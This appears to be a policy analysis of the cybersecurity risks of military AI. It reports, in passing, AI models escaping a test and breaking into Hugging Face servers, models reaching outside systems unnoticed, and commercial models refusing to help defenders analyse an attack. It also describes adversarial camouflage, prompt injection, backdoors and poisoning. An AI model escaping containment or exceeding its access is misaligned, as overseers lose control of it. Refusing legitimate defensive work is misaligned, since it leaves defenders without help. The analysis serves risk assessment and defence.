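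Having the weights helps some attacks more than others. For the foam board on the car roof, designing against the right detector raised the success rate by perhaps ten or fifteen percentage points. For the umbrella, nearly all of the success depended on designing against the right tracker. On recorded video, the patterns that pulled drones closest scored an average of 53.6% against the trackers they were designed for and 4.0% against others. One attack can also help with another, as Xie and colleagues point out, because a drone lured into a net is in much better condition for study than one that has hit a tree.

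Drones of one type often run the same model, so a single wreck could expose all the others until the owner changes the model. A pattern that worked against one drone should also work against the rest. Damage or encryption may stop the enemy from extracting the model's weights, and no public case shows an army recovering them from a wreck and using them. If the drone is sold commercially, the enemy can buy one instead of finding a wreck.

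### What experts expect

Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, looks at a wider range of attacks. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, produced this study with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist. It rests on desk research, interviews and a closed workshop in Washington, so its findings are expert judgement and not measurements. Kunertova divides military AI into data, algorithms and computing power, each of which an enemy can attack in several ways:

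| Target | Hacking or espionage | Physical or electromagnetic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Mislabel training data or plant triggers in it | Blind or spoof sensors, disable relay satellites |
| Algorithms | Steal or alter weights | Jam or spoof several sensors so that the model makes errors |
| Computing power | Hide backdoors in chips, tamper with cloud services | Cut power, cooling or undersea cables, or burn out electronics with microwaves |

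The experts at the workshop thought the most likely actions were blinding reconnaissance sensors, spreading misinformation to confuse the algorithms, cutting undersea cables, and spying on suppliers' laboratories. Most of these are old methods that require no knowledge of machine learning. The experts considered computing power the least vulnerable of the three parts. They worried more about people than about any of the three, because people fall for phishing, trust machines too readily and lose skills they no longer practise. They rated nuclear weapons designed to destroy electronics with an electromagnetic pulse as both the least likely and the most escalatory response to an AI-guided drone attack.

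### Old tricks and new ones

Kunertova argues that military AI creates no fundamentally new kind of vulnerability but changes the consequences. The paint on Russian trucks in Ukraine partly supports this. In June 2026 RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, reported that Russian forces had painted trucks in bold stripes while Ukraine was sending drones, some with AI, against supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front. Navies painted ships like this in the First World War. TWZ's *Russian trucks get dazzle paint to throw off AI enabled drones* explains that the ships' stripes made it harder for a man at a periscope to judge course and speed, and that the trucks' stripes are meant to confuse "an artificial eye".

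The stripes may fool a drone's model just by making a truck look unlike the trucks in its training pictures. They probably weren't calculated as the Peugeot's wrapping was. Todd Humphreys, of a radionavigation laboratory at the University of Texas, says in RNL's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that any one paint scheme would have "a brief shelf life", because the other side can retrain its model on thousands of pictures of striped trucks. An expert quoted in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) says the result depends on the sensors and algorithms, and on whether the paint also hides the truck's heat. Nobody has published figures on how many drones the stripes have fooled.

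A striped truck on a brown road is very easy for a person to see, so the paint makes sense only if fooling the model matters more than hiding from the pilot. According to RNL's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), remote operators still fly the drones, so for now a person can often correct the model's mistake, but nobody would be there to correct a drone that finds and attacks targets alone.

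Kunertova notes that radio jamming works only on drones that communicate, so it pushes armies towards drones that don't. To stop one of these, the enemy has to defeat its model. The methods for doing so differ from older decoys mainly in how an army can develop them. An army once had to put a decoy in a field and wait to see whether anyone bombed it. With a captured or copied model, it can first try many patterns on a computer, though the Peugeot example suggests that it should still test them on a real vehicle.

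## Is deploying AI a low-risk step for cybersecurity?

Experiments show that an enemy can subvert an AI system, but not how much risk an armed force takes on when it gives such a system to its staff. That risk could be small if enemies can't get into the network, if people check what the system produces, or if enemies have easier ways to get what they want. The public argument about this is almost entirely American.

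### Who says the risk is low

No senior official seems to have said publicly that deploying AI carries little cyber risk. Major Michael Kanaan, a deputy chief information officer in the Pentagon's AI office, came closest in July 2024. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he told the Defense Innovation Board that routine office tasks "offer a lower barrier to entry and present less risk". He also called the need for "entirely new cyber risk frameworks" a misconception and blamed it on people overestimating AI.

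Kanaan was comparing office work with warfighting, and in 2024 most military chatbots could only chat, so his remark isn't a claim that AI is safe. But his examples of simple tasks included translation for intelligence analysts and flight schedules for pilots, and an enemy would want to read both.

Government lawyers came close to saying the opposite in March 2026, when they told a federal court that "AI systems are acutely vulnerable to manipulation", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. They were defending the exclusion of Anthropic, and they meant manipulation by the company itself. But they made the claim about AI systems in general, while the department was offering another company's model to three million people. Two appeals judges later raised the concern that Claude is opaque. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting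 in court arguments* (2026) points out that this is true of AI models generally.

The assumption that deploying AI is low-risk is easier to find in practice than in speeches. A former leader of the CIA's digital transformation writes in The Cipher Brief that many senior leaders approach AI security as they would any older system. Officials also tend to answer questions about the model by citing the cloud's certification. When ChatGPT and Grok joined GenAI.mil, a reporter asked whether staff could use ChatGPT for work such as targeting or intelligence analysis. An official replied that the platform's tools are certified at Impact Level 5, according to NOTUS's *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok*, and did not address those uses.

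### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Department of War to become "AI-first" in a memorandum titled *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend. Hegseth didn't define the word or estimate either risk.

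His orders follow from that ranking. The department must be able to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that isn't in law. Hegseth also wants to eliminate "blockers", which seem to include authorisations to operate, testing and certification. The wording could also mean that these are the things being blocked, but the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation", which suggests they are the blockers.

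The public text doesn't discuss enemy attacks on the department's own models. It mentions fighting AI-enabled enemies in two of its seven main projects, but that is a different problem. A classified annex may cover such attacks on the department's models.

According to a critique in Inkstick, the strategy measures success by how fast the department adopts technology, not by reliability. This is slightly unfair, because Hegseth also asked for measures of "mission impact". But measuring adoption speed or mission impact would not reveal a backdoor that nobody had triggered yet.

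Hegseth could think AI is quite dangerous and still accept the risk because he believes falling behind China is worse. That would be reasonable if someone had compared the two dangers, but the public strategy contains no such comparison.

### The June 2026 presidential memorandum

On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which applies to the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. Like Hegseth, he wants the most advanced models in use "without delay", but his memorandum, unlike Hegseth's public text, deals directly with tampering. It requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

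This goal is impossible to meet literally, since an enemy with the right paint may be able to degrade a recognition model. Trump suggests "contractual clauses or other means", but a supplier's contract doesn't bind an enemy. The goal is still useful because it requires officials to plan for tampering.

Trump gave officials 120 days, until 3 October, to draft baseline security practices for AI and standard ways to test it. He set the same deadline for buying new models faster. By that deadline, GenAI.mil had been running for almost ten months, so the department put AI into mass use well before the baseline was due. Officials have to review both documents before publication and may keep parts of the test methods secret, so outsiders may not know when the documents are finished. Trump also called for a national AI test range, if Congress funds it.

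The memorandum usefully defines "AI incident response" to cover both technical malfunctions and hostile attacks, so staff can start investigating before they know which they are dealing with.

Readers disagree about whether the memorandum makes AI policy more cautious. GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes an attempt to speed up adoption while hardening systems against theft and manipulation. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a more cautious stance than the administration took before. The Electronic Privacy Information Center chose the opposite headline, *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The center is mainly concerned with civil liberties, and it could be right that the memorandum weakens those protections even if the security provisions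 are stricter than before.

The Navy followed the January ranking more closely. Its July strategy repeats that slowness is riskier than imperfect alignment and calls for putting language models and agents on warships, where they must work without outside communications, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. The strategy would also "push risk determinations to the lowest level", according to Ocean News' *Navy Approves AI & Data Strategy to Strengthen Maritime Superiority*. A ship's officers know best how a wrong answer would harm them, but they are badly placed to judge whether a model's weights are sound.

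A new AI War Council is supposed to approve wartime changes to data sharing, classification and AI deployment in advance, by the end of December 2026, according to an order quoted in DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026). Deciding these things in peacetime makes sense, but a system's access could then expand in a crisis, when an enemy is trying hardest to exploit it, without anyone reassessing the risk.

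### The case for low risk

The argument that deploying AI is low-risk is quite good. The armed forces use government versions of these models on accredited clouds, with controls on who can log in. When a model runs on a classified network, even its maker may have no access to it. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic told the appeals court that it has no "kill switch" for a model the Pentagon has deployed, that it cannot see how the model is used, and that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them.

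People also read a draft before they send it, and most drafts cover routine subjects. An enemy who wants a unit's files can send a phishing e-mail or buy a stolen password without doing any machine learning research. A year of mass use has produced no publicly confirmed disaster.

This argument is probably right for a chat tool that receives only what a user types and produces only text. It gets weaker as the tool is connected to more systems, and each part of it weakens for a different reason.

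### What accreditation leaves out

Impact Level 5 covers the cloud, not the model's behaviour or who controls the model. NOTUS reports that OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon lets the company keep control of its safety systems and supply its models through the cloud. It isn't clear whether the same terms cover the version on GenAI.mil. Such control could help stop an attack, but it could also let the company change the model's behaviour, which the Pentagon said it feared Anthropic might do.

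Responsibility for the model's behaviour is split as well. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, says AI companies are responsible for safeguarding their models against exploitation (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). But the department's authorising officials are not responsible for model performance. NIST researchers admitted in 2024 that available defences "lack robust assurances that they fully mitigate the risks", so a company may not be able to prevent a weakness. If it can't, and the official who approves the system doesn't have to look for the weakness, the people using the model may be the first to find it.

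### How much a human check catches

Officials often cite the time AI saves. Michael said a report to Congress that would otherwise take 200 staff hours now takes five (Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use*). According to The Decoder, a Navy program reportedly cut a submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes.

An officer who reworked the submarine plan from scratch would lose all the time saved. Checking work is often faster than doing it, since it may take only minutes to see that a route crosses shallow water. But checking is slow when the error is an omission, such as a minefield missing from a summary, because the reviewer has to go back to the sources to find it. Neither time saving is reported with a measure of how carefully people checked the result.

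Reviewers don't have to be careless for errors to get through. Suppose a system proposes 340 targets a day, the pace at which American forces struck Iran, and an enemy has corrupted 1% of the proposals. If reviewers catch 90% of the bad ones:

340 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.34 a day

That is about one every three days, or 13 over the 38 days of strikes. The two percentages are invented, but the calculation shows why review that works well for a few decisions may not be enough for thousands.

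It is unclear how much military staff defer to these systems. An expert quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set* warns of "a risk of overconfidence", but Rogelberg cites a private-sector survey in which only 9% of workers trusted AI for complex tasks. People who say they distrust AI may still accept its answer late in a long shift, so the survey is weak evidence of how they behave at work.

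Human review also comes too late for some attacks. If an assistant sends delivery dates to an enemy's server while preparing a summary, the officer who checks the summary can't undo the leak.

### Office tools don't stay simple

GenAI.mil launched with web search and document retrieval, and users soon built agents on it. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced a separate plan to put commercial models on its secret networks, where they would support combat decisions as well as office work. The Decoder reports a further plan to let companies train special versions on classified data, which could leave secrets in the models' weights.

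Each new permission may look small to the person who approves it. Letting the assistant read one shared folder is sensible if people spend hours searching it. After 20 such decisions, the assistant may be able to read most of a headquarters' files, although nobody decided that it should. Hegseth's strategy adds pressure to grant access, because anyone who refuses a data request from the department's AI office must justify the refusal within seven days.

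Deploying AI also changes people's habits. In *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (2026), Michael Aaron Cody argues that the main danger is ordinary carelessness. He cites research in which users revealed more to conversational software than to humans or in questionnaires. Service members have already posted restricted documents on a video game's forum to win arguments about tanks, so it seems plausible that some will paste too much into an official chatbot. Many unclassified details collected in one place can also reveal something secret. The risk is more of leaks than of subversion, but every extra document makes a hijacked assistant more valuable to an enemy.

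Even if phishing is the easiest way into a headquarters, deploying AI can still add to the total risk, so the existence of easier attacks doesn't show that AI is low-risk. AI can also make a successful phishing attack more useful. An attacker with an officer's password once had to search through the files, but can now ask the AI assistant to do it.

Deploying AI also gives phishers new messages to imitate. When GenAI.mil launched, a pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on military computers. A senior Army official told DefenseScoop that people in the office wondered whether someone had hacked them. They were right to be suspicious, since an enemy could quickly copy that pop-up.

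### The public record of attacks

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an enemy subverting an armed force's AI, though an incident database might record one that news coverage missed. None of the events that look similar at first qualifies.

The closest thing to an official accusation involves alleged sabotage by a supplier. Judge Rita Lin found that the Pentagon had acted without "any articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). The appeals court that upheld the other designation accepted that there was a risk, but a risk can exist without any past sabotage.

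Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, describes another candidate, a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into servers at Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Hugging Face is a civilian company, and no enemy had corrupted the models.

| Case | What the evidence supports | Why it isn't a confirmed subversion of military AI |
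|---|---|---|
| Striped Russian trucks in Ukraine | Good evidence of the paint, with experts' explanations of its purpose | Nobody has shown that it fooled the drones' models |
| Chinese military research on camouflage boards | Published tests, including some with drones | The researchers attacked models of their own choosing |
| Feared sabotage of Claude | A dispute about what the company might do | No evidence of tampering |
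| OpenAI models at Hugging Face | Both companies confirmed it | Civilian victim, and no enemy behind it |
| A drone that takes marked vehicles for civilian buildings | A scenario in The Cipher Brief | The author made it up as an illustration |

Attackers have turned civilians' AI tools against them, as when they hijacked coding assistants in 2025, but there is no known case with a military victim.

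The lack of cases would be reassuring if armed forces noticed most attacks and published them. Weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which its models had reached outside systems. In two, Ondrejka writes, the affected organisations hadn't noticed. Those intrusions were into ordinary computers, which keep logs. He expects military planning software to "fail quietly", with nobody noticing the faults until a crisis. His company, Onebrief, sells such software and wants better testing ranges, so he has an interest in the subject, but here he is criticising the kind of product he sells.

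Few people were looking for subverted models when the armed forces bought their older AI. In 2019 Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence agencies' research office, said less than 1% of AI development money went to addressing these vulnerabilities (Strout, 2019, *The 3 major security threats to AI*). The share has probably risen since.

Suppose an armed force notices one successful attack in three and publishes one in ten of those it notices. Each attack then has a 1 in 30 chance of becoming public. If ten attacks had succeeded, the chance of hearing about none of them would be:

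(29/30)^10 ≈ 0.71

So even if ten attacks had succeeded, probably none would have come to light. By the rule of three, it would take about 90 successful attacks before the chance of none coming to light fell to 5%. These rates are guesses, and the calculation assumes that attacks come to light independently.

The lack of public reports is better evidence against some attacks than others. Thousands of people would know if an enemy had wiped a whole command's files, but a backdoor that an enemy is saving for a war would leave no public trace. GenAI.mil also has only a one-year record.

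### The cost of not deploying

Keeping AI away from staff also has drawbacks, but Michael's example of congressional reports is a weak one. If each of the roughly 1,400 reports that Congress demanded in 2020 had taken 200 hours, and AI had cut that to five, it would have saved 273,000 hours, or the work of roughly 140 full-time staff. That is not much in a department of about 3.5 million people, and Rogelberg notes that it isn't clear whether the AI's work is any good.

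Other savings could matter more. CFR's *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* argues that AI can write contracts in hours instead of weeks and predict when aircraft need maintenance. It also warns that a shrinking workforce may no longer be able to work the old way. In war, faster planning may also save lives, a benefit that staff hours don't measure.

Lacking a usable AI model can also weaken cybersecurity. After the break-in at Hugging Face, defenders used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job they said would usually take days. The commercial models they tried first refused to help, because evidence of an attack looks much like a request for one, so they used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that they could run themselves. A military defender without an approved model might have to do the same, or work more slowly than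 the attacker.

Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* similarly argues that organisations whose security consists mostly of slow compliance work will adopt AI late and, until they do, will be easy targets for attackers who already use it.

Staff without an official AI tool may also use an unofficial one. In June 2026 the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency warned that such "shadow AI" could leak data. An official chat tool would probably reduce that risk.

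These arguments support giving AI to network defenders and a plain chat tool to everyone else, but they don't show that the chat tool needs access to everyone's email.

### A chat tool before and after it can read mail

Expected loss is the chance of an incident multiplied by the loss it would cause. The example below is a headquarters with 1,000 staff, and all its numbers are illustrative. Only the 2% chance that a planted document hijacks the model has some basis, as it is near the low end of what Ye and colleagues measured.

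At first the tool has no connections, so a hostile document reaches it only when someone pastes the text in, perhaps once a year. A hijack can only produce a false summary, which costs $100,000 in wasted work.

- Expected loss: 0.02 × $100,000 = $2,000 a year

The headquarters then connects the tool to mail and files and lets it open web pages. Anyone can send an e-mail, so 20 hostile documents now reach the tool each year. If each has a 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. A hijacked tool can now send out a convoy schedule, and changing the plan after a leak costs $10 million.

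- Expected loss: 0.33 × $10 million ≈ $3.3 million a year

The model and its accreditation are the same, but the expected loss is now more than 1,600 times as large because an incident is about 17 times as likely and causes 100 times as much loss.

To include the benefits, suppose an hour of staff time is worth $60. The plain tool saves each person 20 hours a year, and the connected tool saves 60 hours. With no official tool, 200 people use public chatbots, each saving 20 hours, and there is a 20% chance of a $2 million leak.

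| Set-up | Time saved | Expected loss | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No official tool | $0.24 million | $0.4 million | −$0.16 million |
| Chat tool without connections | $1.2 million | $0.002 million | about $1.2 million |
| Chat tool with mail, files and web | $3.6 million | $3.3 million | about $0.3 million |

On these numbers, having no official tool is the worst choice and the plain tool is the best. But if a leak cost less than about $7.2 million, the connected tool would be better than the plain one. No good public data exists on what a leak costs or how many hostile documents arrive, so two honest officials could reach opposite decisions.

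The calculation probably also understates the risk of the connected tool, because an average over quiet years doesn't reflect when an enemy would attack or how many headquarters one attack could reach. An enemy would choose the week when the convoy matters most, so an attack is most likely when it would do the most damage. If 1,000 headquarters used the same assistant, one well-written e-mail might work in many of them on the same day.

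### How much risk is acceptable?

Even with an estimate of expected loss, someone must judge whether the loss is acceptable. Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that the wrong people have been making that judgment. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry.

Khlaaf and West begin with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and helped found the analysis of nuclear risk. Starr thought that in a democracy, engineers should measure a risk and public institutions should decide how much of it to accept. He suggested that nuclear power should never expose a person to more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year, similar to the risks of ordinary life. He proposed this limit during the arms race with the Soviet Union, from which Khlaaf and West conclude that a race is no reason to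 abandon such limits.

Nobody has agreed on a similar threshold for AI. Khlaaf and West say that AI companies and safety organisations have filled the gap, using a supposed race with China to justify more risk. They also object that AI companies offer general benchmark scores, which can't show that a model is fit to select targets, whereas an aviation authority certifies a particular aircraft design for particular conditions.

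Khlaaf and West argue that commercial models bring new supply chains and new ways for attackers to get in, and that the military versions aren't well separated from the public ones. An armed force that lowers its standards to beat a rival may therefore give that rival more to attack, which is why they call the result a self-fulfilling prophecy. They cite Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, then the Navy's chief information officer, who warned of built-in security weaknesses in commercial models and advised against using them in operations.

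They also criticise the Pentagon for replacing a task force on generative AI with an "AI Rapid Capabilities Cell" for quick experiments. The cell launched GenAI.mil eight months after their paper came out. The January strategy fits their description too, since Hegseth ranked one risk above another without setting a threshold for either.

Parts of Khlaaf and West's argument now look weaker. They treat the military benefits of AI as largely unproven, but American forces have since relied on Maven throughout a major air campaign. They don't estimate the harm delay would cause or cite a case in which lower standards let an enemy into a system. They also complain about technologists taking over, but that applies only partly to the January decision to rank speed above alignment, which a cabinet member made, not an AI company.

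Their preferred kind of threshold also has trouble with an intelligent enemy. They give the example of Safety Integrity Levels, which engineers use to rate protective systems by how often they fail when needed:

| Level | Chance of failure when needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% |

A truck-finding model that passed 10,000 random tests would have a failure rate below about 0.03%, which is low enough for level 3. If it had a backdoor, it could still miss nearly every truck that carried the trigger. The levels work for a valve because it sticks at random, not when an attacker chooses. For a model under attack, it may be more useful to set a limit on the damage the system could do if an enemy controlled it. The owner can estimate that damage from the system's permissions, without knowing how often an attack would succeed.

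## What rules have armed forces adopted?

The main public American rules on securing military AI mostly tell officials to choose safeguards, write policies and report to Congress. None sets a limit on the damage a system could do in enemy hands. Whether a document is binding depends on its legal form. Congress can bind the defence department by statute, and the department's leaders can bind its organisations by instruction, but a guide is only advice. AI suppliers' obligations come mostly from their contracts, so a new security rule usually binds them only when the department writes it into those contracts.

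### The guide's lists of threats and controls

The AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide, which adapts the Risk Management Framework to AI, goes into the most detail. The Department of Defense issued it in July 2024 and revised it in July 2025, mainly to add controls for the models themselves. An appendix divides an AI system's life into four stages. For each stage, one table lists threats, mostly taken from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, and another lists controls from the government's standard set.

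| Stage | Threats listed | Controls listed |
|---|---|---|
| Design and purchase | 1 | 15 |
| Development | 4 | about 200 |
| Deployment and use | 23 | about 120 |
| Monitoring | 3 | 5 |

The guide links threats to controls only by stage. It lists 23 threats to a system in use, including model extraction, model inversion, evasion and floods of junk data, and gives one paragraph of general advice for all of them. A separate table lists the 120 or so controls and shows whether each applies to the model, the server or both, but not which threat it is meant to stop.

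Many of these controls are ordinary ones, such as password rules, automatic log-outs and backups, which help against someone trying to steal or replace a model's weights. A few suit AI particularly well, including provenance records and "tainting" (planting false data so that the owner can recognise a leak). An army worried about painted trucks would find evasion on the first list, but would have to work out for itself which of the 120 controls might help. Monitoring might reveal such an attack, but probably none of the controls would stop it.

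There is also little guidance specific to language models. The tables list "injection attacks" without explaining them, and the controls, such as checking inputs and filtering outputs, were written for all software. This is partly because even the revised guide came out five months before GenAI.mil opened. The department's description of the appendix as "a reasonable starting point" seems fair.

The guide leaves most decisions to the organisation that owns the system. Each organisation selects the controls it considers appropriate and feasible, and keeps "the autonomy to determine its own risk tolerance". It can't skip steps of the framework, and it has to record where it departs from the standard set of controls. An authorising official can even accept the risk of not monitoring an AI system if the official documents the reasons.

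Some of this freedom to choose safeguards makes sense, since a drone and a personnel database face different threats. But it also means two commands could run the same model with very different safeguards, and nobody outside them would know which had chosen well.

The guide does not apply retroactively to systems already in operation. Organisations should use it when they upgrade those systems, "where feasible", and in their annual review of controls. In theory, an older system such as Maven, which dates from 2017, should have caught up within about a year. But organisations use the annual review to check the controls they have chosen, so those that chose few may have little to check.

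The department also advises staff to destroy a system's weights when they retire it, because weights can reveal training data. They should also destroy the data itself, test results and stored copies of the software. In a cloud, they do this by destroying the encryption keys. Staff cannot follow this advice for a drone that has come down behind enemy lines.

In 2024, the US Army started work on its own scheme, the AI Layered Defense Framework, with a library of risks and controls and three layers of protection, so that an attacker who gets past one safeguard still has to beat the next. If the library tied each risk to particular controls, it would fix the main weakness of the department's tables. The Army asked companies for comments, but there seems to be no public sign that it finished the framework or made its programmes follow it.

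### What Congress ordered for 2026

Congress sets defence policy each year in a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The act for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025, nine days after GenAI.mil was announced. Four of its sections deal with the security of military AI.

| Section | What the department must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1512 | Adopt an AI security policy for the whole department | 16 June 2026 |
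| 1512 | Review its AI security and report to Congress | 31 August 2026 |
| 1513 | Write a security framework for AI and apply it to suppliers | None, but a progress update by 16 June 2026 |
| 1515 | Add AI to mandatory cybersecurity training | 18 December 2026 |
| 1533 | Set up a team to oversee the assessment of models | 1 June 2026 |
| 1533 | Finish a standard framework for assessing models | 1 June 2027 |
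| 1533 | Assess all major AI systems | 1 January 2028 |

The policy under Section 1512 must cover an AI system's whole life, including testing, auditing, monitoring and staff training. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, names seven threats that the policy must address:

- model serialization attacks, which hide harmful instructions in a stored model file
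- model tampering
- data leakage
- prompt injection
- model extraction
- jailbreaks, which get a model to break its owner's restrictions
- supply-chain attacks

The list omits evasion attacks, which is an odd gap in a law for armed forces. The list begins with "including", so the department can add them, and Congress also asked for standards that protect AI against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation". But an official who worked only from the list would protect the model file, the server and the chatbot, and might never think about the painted truck.

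Data poisoning is also missing from this list, but it appears in Section 1513. The summary in the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) places it under Section 1512, which doesn't match the statute.

According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress used Section 1532 to bar the department from using or buying AI from China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, and the section names the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The Secretary can waive the ban case by case, such as for research or counterterrorism. A military team that wanted to use a Chinese open-weight model, as Hugging Face's defenders did, would presumably need a waiver.

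### The missing policy and report

Neither the policy due in June nor the report due in August seems to be public. About three weeks before the August deadline, the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* described the report as still due.

That doesn't show that the department missed either deadline. Section 1512 requires it to send the report to the two armed services committees, but doesn't require it to publish the report or the policy. The report is also supposed to identify gaps in the department's defences, which is a good reason to keep at least part of it secret.

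Still, the report should contain information that outsiders lack. Congress asked for an assessment of current practices across the department and of the risks from authorised and unauthorised AI software. It also asked which commercial products could protect AI systems while they run, and whether the department needs more money or legal powers. Without the policy, outsiders can't tell what an authorising official must now do about a possible backdoor, or whether the Tailoring Guide is still only advice.

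### Rules for suppliers

AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) describes a framework for companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department. The framework must cover insider threats, counterfeit parts, data poisoning, tampering, theft and incident reporting. It applies to the weights, source code and training data as well as the finished system, and to the software that companies use to evaluate a model. Including evaluation software is sensible because an attacker who tampers with the evaluation can make a bad model look good.

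The requirements are supposed to rise with the risk. Suppliers would have to protect the most capable systems, which enemies are most likely to want, to a standard similar to that for national security systems, the government's most sensitive networks.

Ferraro calls the section "an important first" in *CMMC for AI*, a commentary from the law firm Crowell & Moring. For now, the section is mostly an order to write rules. Suppliers will get new duties only when the department changes its procurement regulations or takes similar action. Congress set no date for such action or for the framework.

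Congress also told the Secretary to weigh the benefits of security against "the costs of slowing the development and deployment" of AI. This is reasonable, since a requirement that no company could meet would leave the department without suppliers. But Hegseth had already decided by January that moving too slowly was the greater risk.

The framework should extend existing schemes where possible, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, under which contractors show that they protect defence information. Anyone writing the AI rules now has to build on a scheme that may soon change. The Washington Examiner reports that on 13 July the Pentagon suspended the scheme's second phase, which was to start on 10 November, and began a review to reduce the burden on companies. In September officials were still going through contractors' comments (Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over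 heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*).

### Which systems get a full assessment

Section 1533 could eventually replace some of the discretion the guide allows with a common standard. It puts the head of the Pentagon's AI office in charge of a team drawn from across the department. The team must write one framework for assessing models, with performance standards, test procedures, documentation and security requirements. The department must then use the framework on every "major" AI system.

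AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) defines AI as "major" if it meets three conditions. It must be part of, or materially affect, an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. It must support military operations or other work of the department. And at least 500 people in the department must use it each year.

GenAI.mil and Maven easily pass the last test, which counts users. A recognition model on a drone might not, even if the drone carries explosives, because perhaps only a few hundred pilots fly that type. Congress didn't define "users", so the answer depends on whether the word includes maintenance crews, or analysts who see the model's output. Counting users makes more sense for office software, where each user may bring in another hostile document, than for a weapon, which can do great harm with one user.

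The department has until two years after GenAI.mil opened to finish these assessments, but Hegseth wants new models in service within 30 days of their release. By January 2028 the department may have replaced many of the models it was using when Congress passed the law. The AI office also runs Maven, so it will help set the standard for its own product.

Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) sets out what such an assessment might include. Apollo points out that an attacker could poison a model so that it pursues goals its commanders never intended. It therefore wants tests for that behaviour, whether or not an enemy caused it, with the acceptable failure rate fixed in advance so that officials cannot adjust it after seeing the results. Apollo's business is testing AI models for deceptive behaviour, so it would probably benefit if the department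 agreed.

### Who will do the work

Congress's auditors have doubts about the department's capacity to oversee its AI. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in October by the Government Accountability Office, examined how the department carries out its "responsible AI" policy, which covers safety and trustworthiness in general, not only security. The auditors found problems with staffing and with cooperation between offices. They recommended that the AI office define members' roles in the forum that discusses these issues and how often it meets.

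By February 2026, the office responsible for this oversight had filled only three of its ten authorised posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). The department had by then reported 378 uses of AI, so other organisations presumably do most of the detailed checking. The 378 can't include every agent that staff have built on GenAI.mil, so it is a poor measure of how much AI there is to oversee.

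*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515* (AGORA, 2025) requires the US Defense Department to add the "unique cybersecurity challenges" of AI to its mandatory training for all service members and civilian employees. It doesn't mention contractors, although they can use GenAI.mil too.

The Pentagon is setting a separate AI training requirement for its cyber workforce. On 17 November Mark Gorak, a senior official in the chief information officer's organisation, said that every cybersecurity role would have AI as "a fundamental requirement in training". Vincent (2026), in *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training*, adds that the department is short of 24,000 people in a cyber workforce of about 240,000.

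It isn't clear how much of this training will cover protecting AI. Gorak also described a timed hiring test that candidates would need AI to finish, which would test how well they use it. Someone can be skilled at searching logs with a chatbot without knowing that a document in those logs could hijack the chatbot. Section 1512 requires training on weaknesses specific to AI, so the unpublished policy may address this.

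### Software written with AI

Since 8 September 2026 the department has also had binding rules for software that developers write with AI. They are part of an instruction on software signed by Kirsten Davies, the chief information officer. According to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026), the instruction encourages the use of AI but treats AI-generated code as "unverified input". Developers remain fully accountable for the result. They must put the code through the same reviews and security tests as any other code, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to a function critical to safety or security.

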